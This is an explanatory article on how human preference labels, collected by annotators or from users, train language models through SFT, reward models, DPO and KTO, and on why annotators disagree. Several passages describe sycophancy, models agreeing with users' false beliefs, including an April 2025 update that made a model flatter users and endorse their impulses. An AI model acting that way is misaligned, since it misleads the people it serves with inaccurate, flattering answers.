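# How human labels of good and bad shape the behaviour of trained models

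## What labels are and where they enter training

In machine learning, a label is information that sets the training target for a given example. For language models, the label is usually a human judgement of whether a reply is good or bad, whether it is better than another reply, or how a good reply would read. Developers of chat assistants collect tens of thousands of these judgements from annotators, who may be paid contractors or users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training on the judgements helps turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It can also produce habits that no developer wanted, such as agreeing with users who are wrong.

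### How a language model assigns probabilities to replies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, state the rule in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a reply y of n tokens:

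log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here π stands for the policy, the model seen as a probability distribution over replies.

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false, and asks the model to confirm it. One possible reply agrees with the user and another corrects the mistake. For simplicity, suppose the correcting reply has three tokens, with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, and its natural logarithm is −1.71. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, so any particular reply has a tiny probability, and the relative probabilities of different replies are what matter in practice.

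In pre-training, developers run a new model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. No annotator takes part, because the text itself provides the target at each position. Xiao and Zhu call this self-supervised learning. A model trained this way reproduces what people write, including their mistakes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

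Fine-tuning continues training from the pre-trained parameters on a much smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour. Xiao and Zhu say this set usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer, compared with billions or trillions of tokens in pre-training. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt with a reply to imitate. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target. For SFT the loss is −log π(y|x), computed only over the reply's tokens because the model doesn't need to learn to write the user's prompt. If fine-tuning on the correcting reply raises the probability of its first token from 0.4 to 0.6 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other two, the probability of the whole reply rises from 0.18 to 0.27 and the loss falls from 1.71 to 1.31.

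### Kinds of label

Annotators can record a judgement in four main forms.

- A demonstration is a reply that a person writes or approves for the model to imitate. For the Great Wall prompt, an annotator would write out the correction.
- A binary mark calls a single reply good (plus-one) or bad (minus-one). A user who presses thumbs-down on the agreeing reply has given it a minus-one.
- A rating puts a single reply on a scale, say 2 out of 7 for the agreeing reply and 6 for the correcting one.
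- A preference pair consists of two replies to the same prompt and a label saying which one the annotator chose and which one the annotator rejected.

Developers often collect labels in one form and train on another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine replies at a time, then split each ranking into all the pairs it implies, so four replies gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. Some annotation forms let people say how strongly they prefer a reply, on a scale of five or eight steps. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still commonly reduce such answers to a plain choice before training. Developers can also turn ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated reply with a randomly picked lower-rated one.

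Each conversion loses or adds information. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown. If both replies agree that the wall is visible from the Moon, the annotator may choose the more polite one, and the pair doesn't record that both are false. Splitting that pair into a plus-one for the chosen reply and a minus-one for the other labels a false reply as good, which the annotator never did.

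### What "supervised" means

"Supervised" has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in ordinary speech. In the ordinary sense, a person who grades a model's replies is supervising it, whatever happens to the grades afterwards. In machine learning, supervised training means adjusting a model's parameters to lower a loss on a fixed set of labelled inputs. Much of what is called learning from human feedback is supervised in this narrower sense.

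Ouyang and colleagues used supervised learning in two steps. They first did supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with about 13,000 training prompts. They then used rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. The loss is small when the chosen reply scores well above the rejected one. It is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two replies' scores determines the odds that one is preferred to the other.

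Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

where π₀ is the base policy, meaning the model before this training step, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to the base policy. Before the first update π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the correcting reply is the chosen one, and training lifts its probability from 0.18 to 0.27 while halving that of the agreeing reply. The loss drops to 0.64. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a simple classification loss, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise presents it as a negative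 log-likelihood that needs no reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes in with the last stage of the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the training procedure has prompts but no target replies. The model samples a reply of its own, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring replies more probable. What it maximises, on average over the sampled replies, is

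r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

where r is the score. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the base policy, which at this stage is the model that came out of SFT. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for the stage, and none carried a human label. Annotators had shaped the starting point through their demonstrations; from there on, their judgements reached the model only through the scores. The separation has a benefit, as Xiao and Zhu point out, because the model can try replies that are absent from the labelled data and improve on them. It also means that the reward model grades replies that no annotator has read.

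Rafailov and colleagues show that, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best solution to the DPO problem is also the best policy for the RLHF objective, which the RL stage optimises. In practice, DPO trains on a fixed collection of pairs, while RL generates new replies during training.

### Prompts, candidate replies and labels

People tend to think of preference data as a set of verdicts, but the verdict is the last of three steps. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of an entry in such a dataset, with prompt p, candidate replies r_A and r_B, and label y, as a product:

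Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Usually a person writes the prompt, language models generate the replies, and a person supplies the label. Human choices affect all three, including the replies.

Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a public test page. They removed near-duplicates, allowed at most 200 prompts per user and had contractors write others. Over 96% of the final set was in English. If few of the prompts in a dataset contain a false belief, annotators get few chances to say what a model should do about one, however careful they are.

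The candidate replies limit what labels can record even more tightly. If both replies to the Great Wall prompt correct the user, or both agree with the user, the label can't show whether the annotator prefers correction. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ between the two replies measurable preferences, and the features that predict the label expressed preferences. They compared two datasets whose annotators had received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. The replies in PRISM came from 21 different models, at a setting that makes sampling more varied, and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four replies with "diverse values", and these differed in content, such as whether they mentioned environmental issues. Movva and colleagues think the sampling method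 is the likely cause, which seems right given the matching instructions, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Lambert adds that pairs work best when the replies come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model has its own patterns of writing.

Only the third factor is the annotator's judgement itself. It is a probability because annotators disagree. If six in ten would choose the agreeing reply, Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p) is 0.6 for that reply, even though the question has a right answer. The developer's instructions can change this probability. During training, Ouyang and colleagues gave priority to helpfulness to the user, but in their final evaluations they asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same pair of replies could get opposite labels under these two sets of priorities.

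### Four uses of a mark

After an annotator has scored the correcting reply +1 and the agreeing reply -1, a developer can use these labels in four ways.

The simplest method is selection. The developer runs SFT on the correcting reply and discards the agreeing one, which gets weight 0 and has no direct effect on the model. A developer who also wants to use the minus-one label can weight the examples by sign, so that training makes the correcting reply more likely and the agreeing reply less likely. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues in *KTO* (2024), is a method of this kind. It doesn't need pairs, only single replies, each labelled good or bad. *SLIME* (2026) describes how KTO's loss has separate multipliers for desirable and undesirable replies, which a developer can adjust when one kind is scarce.

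A third option is to give the mark to the model as input. In conditional SFT, the developer puts a control token meaning "good" or "bad" before each reply and trains the model on all the replies. The model learns to write both kinds, and the developer supplies the "good" token when the model is used. The fourth option is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the marks. Of the four uses, only this one produces scores for replies nobody has marked.

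Ethayarajh and colleagues compared several of these methods on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. A version of PPO that trained only on existing replies, with rewards of just +1 and −1, did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Both methods matched or beat conditional SFT, though the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. Up to 7 billion, none of the methods improved much on SFT alone. KTO matched or exceeded DPO across the sizes they tried. Splitting a preference pair into two separate labels therefore seems to preserve much of its value, at least on the mixture of public datasets they used.

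### From video clips to mixed feedback

Learning from human comparisons is older than chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two clips, each one or two seconds long, showed better behaviour by a simulated robot or an Atari player. They fitted a reward function to the answers by supervised learning and trained the agent on it with RL. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip that nobody knew how to specify in code. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using some 65,000 comparisons. They objected to relying on demonstrations alone because the loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. Annotators preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter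 model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the full sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO to general instructions, employing about 40 contractors, to produce InstructGPT. Annotators preferred its smallest version to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

Developers have since mixed human labels with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT on replies written by people or existing models, followed by RL on a weighted set of reward signals. These signals reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification of model behaviour and whether users like them. An April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. OpenAI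 withdrew the update within days because the model had begun flattering people and endorsing their doubts and impulses.

In AI feedback, a language model compares or grades replies in place of the human annotator. People may then contribute only a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for the grading model. Rafailov and colleagues already mention this arrangement for judgements of harmfulness. A criterion such as "corrects factual errors in the user's message" would settle the Great Wall pair every time, but a person still had to think of it. Other labels come from automatic checks. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Some instructions include a testable condition, such as starting every sentence with the letter g. For these, Lambert describes prompting a model with and without the condition, then storing the two replies as chosen and rejected,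 respectively, under the prompt that includes the condition.

According to Lambert, people outside the companies don't know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much comes from other models. He reports that much of the remaining human effort goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do.

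## How annotators arrive at a judgement

An annotator's choice between two replies depends on the replies, the developer's written guideline, how the annotator interprets that guideline, and what the annotator knows and believes. Annotators often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

### From the guideline to the click

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies, in a programme called Project Lily. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes the procedure using leaked instruction guides and the account of someone who works with the prompts. A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of that user's past chatbot use. The reviewer writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies. The ratings run from one to seven, according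 to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*.

A reviewer's written summary of what the user wants can determine the rating. For the prompt about the Great Wall, one reviewer might write that the user wants to know whether the wall is visible from the Moon, while another might write that the user wants support for something they already believe. The reply that agrees with the user satisfies only the second request.

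In its guides, OpenAI asks for replies that are accurate, helpful and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that reviewers mark down stock "AI-speak", a patronising tone, too many emojis, and sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's view even when it is wrong. They also penalise replies in which the model claims a personal life, such as "as a chef, I like to...", but accept "I found some information". Some of these rules conflict, since a reviewer has to decide when warmth becomes sycophancy. One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

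Project Lily reviewers don't check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes. A reviewer who knows that the Great Wall of China is invisible from the Moon will probably mark down the reply that agrees with the user, but one who shares the user's misconception has no reason to, and may mark down the correction as patronising. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team evaluates accuracy separately.

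Other companies buy similar work. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review too. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who works on a platform called Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks, rating replies in real, anonymised chats against a rubric. Most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour, while Project Lily reportedly pays over $50.

### How often annotators agree

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured agreement on a sample from Anthropic's widely used 2022 preference dataset. Thirty-three graduate students relabelled 720 pairs of replies, half from the dataset's helpfulness part and half from its harmlessness part. Two students judged each pair, each choosing reply A, reply B or neither.

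The two students gave the same answer 59% of the time. In 22% of cases only one of them had no preference, and in the remaining 19% they chose opposite replies. Some of the agreement is luck, because two people answering at random in the students' overall proportions (43% A, 37% B and 20% neither) would match in 0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20² = 36% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.40 in a version that treats opposite choices as a worse disagreement than one student choosing a reply and the other choosing "neither".

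The students also rated each reply by itself, at a different time, on a scale from one to five. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted these ratings into preferences, they matched the students' own direct choices in only 60% of cases. Many of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, and reversals made up 12%. Still, students disagreed with themselves across the two formats about as much as they disagreed with each other.

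These figures probably understate what a developer with detailed rules can achieve. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality" without defining it, to leave room for personal interpretation. Their annotators were also students on a course rather than experienced contractors.

Annotators can disagree for several reasons. Suppose two of them prefer different responses in the Great Wall pair. One may believe the myth or have clicked the wrong button, an error that a fact-check or more labels from informed people would correct. Or both may know the facts, but one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive, in which case the guideline is unclear and the developer needs to rewrite it. Or they may read the guideline the same way but disagree about whether correcting a harmless mistake is worth spoiling someone's mood. This is a difference of values, which can also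 divide groups of annotators from different backgrounds, and neither more labels nor clearer wording would remove it.

The stored data look the same in every case, with one vote for each reply. A developer who takes the majority label treats all disagreement as error. Dsouza and Kovatchev found some evidence against the idea that the items themselves cause the disagreement. Few examples were ambiguous in both question formats, since the pairs that sharply divided annotators in one format had an overlap of about 25% with those that did so in the other.

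### Labels made up on the spot

An annotator may also have had no opinion until asked for one. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey researchers have known about this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave almost uncorrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a genuine preference, which stays much the same when the question is repeated or reworded, from three kinds of response that don't reflect one. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may change with the day or the wording. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task or a word that annotators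 understand differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two existing datasets to look for unstable answers. In PRISM, annotators score replies from 1 to 100. The researchers compared pairs of very similar exchanges and counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. About 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and about 27% of annotators had at least one such pair. When they looked only at cases where one annotator had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt more than once, they found 44 inconsistencies. One person rated a plain greeting from the model 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that a reader could find balanced or evasive.

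Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. The 57% applies only to answers that had already proved inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most preference labels reflect no real opinion. The researchers inferred the causes from the content and the scores. A greeting gives people little to have an opinion about, which makes the non-attitude interpretation plausible, but careless clicking would look much the same.

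Their second dataset, PluriHarms, gives better evidence that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because its makers had removed people who failed attention checks. Its annotators rated how harmful a prompt was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone might take the second prompt for an engineering question, which supports the idea that wording swayed the score but also makes it less certain that the two prompts are equivalent.

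Most labels in this test were stable, but the unstable ones can still change the outcome because they don't cancel out. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, average harm ratings rose and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

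That figure concerns prompts, not model replies, and comes from one dataset with small groups of annotators. It doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are correct. Part of the link could be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering would then favour severe annotators as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't easily screen for it at recruitment.

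Consistency checks also miss someone who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive", because that person will pass every repeat test while measuring something the developer didn't intend. To find such people, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether the same item works differently across groups.

### Distress and fatigue

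Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that an annotator's condition during the work can also make labels unstable. They hypothesise that people under sustained strain, for instance after hours of reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer replies that offer immediate sympathy and strong validation.

Nobody has yet shown this in real preference annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of it, and offer definitions, predictions and a plan for a pilot study. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers view large volumes of violent and abusive material. To test the most direct prediction, that annotators increasingly prefer validating replies as they see more of this material, researchers would need companies' private records of what each annotator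 saw and when.

The arithmetic shows why the question matters. Let p₀ be the probability that an annotator in an ordinary state chooses the more validating reply, f the share of labels given under strain, and δ the change that strain makes to the probability. The average across all labels is then

p = p₀ + fδ

If p₀ is 0.50, a fifth of labels come from strained annotators (f = 0.2) and strain adds 0.15 (δ = 0.15), the average rises to 0.53. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't bring it back to 0.50, because strain shifts the average in one direction. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two replies' scores is then log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. These inputs are illustrative, as nobody has measured f or δ.

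Shared working conditions would also make annotators' judgements correlated. If annotators work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The average shift stays the same, but the developer can estimate it less precisely.

### Beliefs about what the model can do

Annotators may also judge a behaviour by whether they think the model can do it reliably. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car is an expert driver but worse if it is a clumsy one, even if a video shows it arriving safely, because it may go over the edge next time.

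Whether an action is good can depend on how well the agent (the system in training) chooses afterwards. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky action leads to a second choice, where the agent wins 10 if it chooses well and loses 10 if it chooses badly. If the agent chooses well with probability q, the risky action is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, which is better than the safe action only if q is above one half. An annotator who overestimates q may reward the risky action when the safe one is better, and so teach the agent to attempt something it can't finish.

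To test whether real people reason like this, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants online and kept 138 after quality checks and balancing, 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

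Accurate beliefs about the agent's error rate weren't always best for training. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a small grid with cliffs and made it act at random some of the time. Labels based on the true error rate gave the best result at error rates of 0, 30% and 50%, but at 10%, labels that assumed a perfect agent did better.

Dandekar and colleagues studied driving, but an annotator of chat replies could plausibly think along similar lines. Someone who believes that a model invents its references might prefer a vaguer reply to one full of citations, even when the citations are real. Someone who trusts the model, or is swayed by an assertive tone, might do the opposite. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits, or showing them recent examples of its behaviour as training goes on.

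### When contractors hand the work to AI

Some labels contain no human judgement of the replies. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that firms supplying contractors to OpenAI have dismissed several for using AI tools. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Mercor, one of the suppliers, says its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

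Other contractors check the annotators' work. According to an internal document, they should judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast completion. These signs are useful for checking written critiques, but when an annotator only chooses between two replies, speed is almost the only sign available.

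If an annotator lets an AI tool make the choice, the developer receives a model's opinion labelled as a person's. Agreement statistics may not expose this. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with one another more than their human annotators did, so a batch of labels that contractors secretly took from AI could look unusually reliable. The models' labels correlated moderately with people's choice of the better reply, but agreed poorly with people on how much better it was. Cox doesn't report any measured effect on OpenAI's models, so the size of the damage is unknown.

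A contractor who had worked for several AI companies described another habit, which was to choose a reply at random or deliberately choose the worst one. If careful annotators choose the correcting reply 80% of the time and a tenth of all labels are random, the share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. If that tenth are instead deliberate reversals of careful annotators' choices, it falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. In both cases most labels still favour the correcting reply, but the preference in the data is weaker than that of careful annotators.

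### What a label is for

How a developer should respond to disagreement depends on why it asked people to judge. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. On the extension account, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case, and should answer as the designers would. On the evidence account, annotators know something the designers don't, either about the facts or about what the public thinks. On the authority account, annotators have a right to decide, as a representative sample of the people affected.

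Suppose ten annotators judge a reply containing strict dieting advice. Six call it harmful and four don't, while the developer thinks it is harmless.

| Account | Whom to recruit | What to do with the 6–4 split |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer does | Label the reply harmless; retrain or replace the six |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, such as dietitians | Treat the majority as evidence that the developer is wrong |
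| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Record that 60% find the reply harmful |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Follow the panel's decision under a fair voting rule, even if the developer disagrees |

Majority voting on a question of fact works only if annotators tend to be right. If each of three annotators has an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 65% of the time. At 40% each, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that figure further. When a misconception is widespread, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, a large and representative panel is therefore good evidence of what people believe but not of whether they are right.

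Coyne finds all three accounts in published work, though developers usually don't state clearly which one they intended. The work of Ouyang and colleagues fits the extension account. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as the evidence account. Project Lily looks mostly like extension, because the contractors apply OpenAI's product decisions about whether a chatbot should use emojis or say "I know what that's like".

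Mixing the accounts can defeat the purpose of collecting labels. A company that wants to learn what the public finds offensive, but drops annotators who disagree with its staff, will mostly learn what its staff think. It may also tell the public that independent people shaped the model when it kept control itself, which Coyne compares to laundering responsibility. Vague instructions can also cause problems. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a person reading this can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. Some of the disagreement in preference data may come from annotators applying different standards.

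One objection to the authority account is that developers hire annotators, write their instructions and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that organisations do sometimes create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. That seems possible in principle, but a contractor whom a company can remove for giving unexpected answers has no such independence. Unstable labels are also harder to deal with on this account. If an annotator acting for the developer gives two answers to one question, the developer can say which is correct. If a panel has authority, there is no outside standard for correcting its answers, so its members need real opinions. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the suitable account for each.

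### Labelling by AI under written principles

Developers can also use AI feedback openly. In one form, Constitutional AI, the language model judges replies against a written list of principles. Coyne notes that early studies found AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and cost much less.

This removes the human judgement of individual replies. No annotator has to guess what a particular user wanted or decide whether a correction sounds rude, and no annotator gets tired or distressed. But people still choose what to value when they write the principles. They have to decide that a reply should correct false beliefs and be warm, and which matters more when the reply about the Great Wall can't do both. Many human annotators would each settle that conflict in their own way, one pair at a time, whereas a few people writing principles can settle it in advance.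 A badly worded principle then affects every label that depends on it.

The principles in Constitutional AI don't settle every judgement, because a model that applies the word "harmful" relies on how people used the word in its pre-training text. Coyne therefore sees the method as a mixture in which the principles extend the designers' judgement and the model supplies a kind of evidence about what the words mean and how people apply them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that AI judges inherit the faults of human annotation and add systematic errors of their own.

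The source of the principles also varies. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative picks them, so the model extends that group's judgement instead of the company's. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to extract principles from existing human labels. If annotators made up some of those labels on the spot, the principles may reflect them.

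## What a plus-one and a minus-one do to a model's probabilities

Once a judgement is in the dataset, training converts it into a small change to the model's parameters. For one example, the change follows the gradient of log π(y|x), the direction that raises the log-probability of reply y fastest. The mark decides whether training moves along that direction or against it. Over a batch of examples the update is

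Δθ = η Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the step size and wᵢ is the weight of example i. The weight is +1 for a reply marked good, −1 for one marked bad and 0 for an example that the developer leaves out. If every weight is +1 or 0, this is supervised fine-tuning on the good replies. Most methods that also learn from bad replies keep this formula but replace the fixed −1 with a weight that shrinks as training goes on.

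### A worked example with three replies

Suppose a model has only three possible replies to the user who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Reply A, with probability 0.60, agrees. Reply B, with probability 0.30, claims that the wall is visible on a clear night, which is also false. Reply C, with probability 0.10, corrects the mistake.

The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results add to 1. The gradient of log π(y) is 1 − π(y) with respect to the logit of y and −π(v) with respect to the logit of any other reply v. With a step size of 1 on the logits, a plus-one on C raises C's logit by 0.90 and lowers those of A and B by 0.60 and 0.30. A minus-one on A lowers A's logit by 0.40 and raises those of B and C by 0.30 and 0.10.

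| Marks applied | A (agrees) | B (also false) | C (corrects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Plus-one on C | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Minus-one on A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Both at once | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Minus-one on A, four times in a row | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

The plus-one triples the probability of the correction. The minus-one lowers A's probability by 0.16, and 0.14 of that goes to B, which nobody marked as good. B gains most because the model's existing probabilities determine where the lost probability goes, and B was already the model's second most likely response.

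When both marks apply at once, their effects on B's logit cancel, but B's probability rises to 0.38 because A has lost more than C has gained. Giving an example a weight of 0 removes it from the sum, but its probability can still change. Deciding which examples get that weight is also a form of labelling.

A real model computes logits for tokens from parameters that all replies share, rather than storing a separate logit for every reply. A plus-one or minus-one on one reply therefore also changes the probabilities of similar replies, including replies to other prompts.

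### Why a penalty needs a limit

A log-probability can't rise above 0, so plus-ones on C have less effect as C approaches certainty. It has no lower limit, so repeated minus-ones on A can keep reducing the loss indefinitely. The downward push on A's logit is 1 − π(A), so it grows as A becomes less likely, from 0.40 at the first step to 0.93 at the fourth, when A has almost disappeared. By then B has 93% of the probability, and C, the correct reply, has fallen to half its original level even though all four marks were accurate.

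Ethayarajh and colleagues saw what may be a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model. When they removed the limits from their KTO loss, so that each example pushed equally hard however far its probability had moved, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1, below the 46.3 the model had scored before any training on marks. The score on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, from 58.6 to 57.3, so the model had probably kept its knowledge but lost the ability to write out usable answers. They removed the limits for good replies as well as bad ones, so the minus-ones may not have caused the drop on their own.

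Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, was among the first ways of limiting the penalty. For each token in a bad text it uses the loss

−log(1 − π(token))

which falls to 0 as the token's probability does. The push on the token's logit equals its current probability. At a probability of 0.01 the push is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for a plain minus-one.

This stops the penalty from growing but doesn't let the developer choose where the probability goes. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, repeat an earlier warning that the method may promote rare or low-quality tokens. That could easily happen when the penalised token had nearly all the probability, because every alternative was then rare. For each bad token, the Cringe loss, which they build on, samples a replacement from the model's most likely candidates and trains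 the model to score it higher than the bad one. The replacement is not necessarily a good token, and in the Great Wall example it would usually be B.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters that marks come in pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 human preference pairs, and a language model compared its replies with those of an older OpenAI model. Before this training, the model won 36.7% of comparisons. After one round, it won 45.9% with the Cringe loss treating each pair as two unrelated marks, 52.0% with a modified version that used the gap between the two replies, and 50.2% with DPO.

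### The KTO loss, term by term

KTO, introduced earlier as a method for single marked replies, limits the push in both directions. Its loss for one reply is λ − v, where

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good reply

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad reply

- The term r is log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], the change in the reply's log-probability since the base policy. It starts at 0 and reaches 0.69 if the probability doubles.
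- The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the current model and the base policy, which is the average of r over the replies the model now writes. Training has to lift a good reply above this average and push a bad one below it.
- The logistic function σ flattens out at both ends, and β sets how quickly it does so.
- The multipliers λ_D and λ_U weight good and bad replies. The λ at the front of the loss is whichever of them applies, and only keeps the loss from going negative.

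At the start r and z₀ are both 0, so with multipliers of 1 every reply has a loss of 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of a bad reply by 50. A 200-token reply reaches this if each token's probability falls by only about 22%. If z₀ is still near 0, the loss is now 0.007, and the push to lower the reply's probability further is about 3% of its initial strength.

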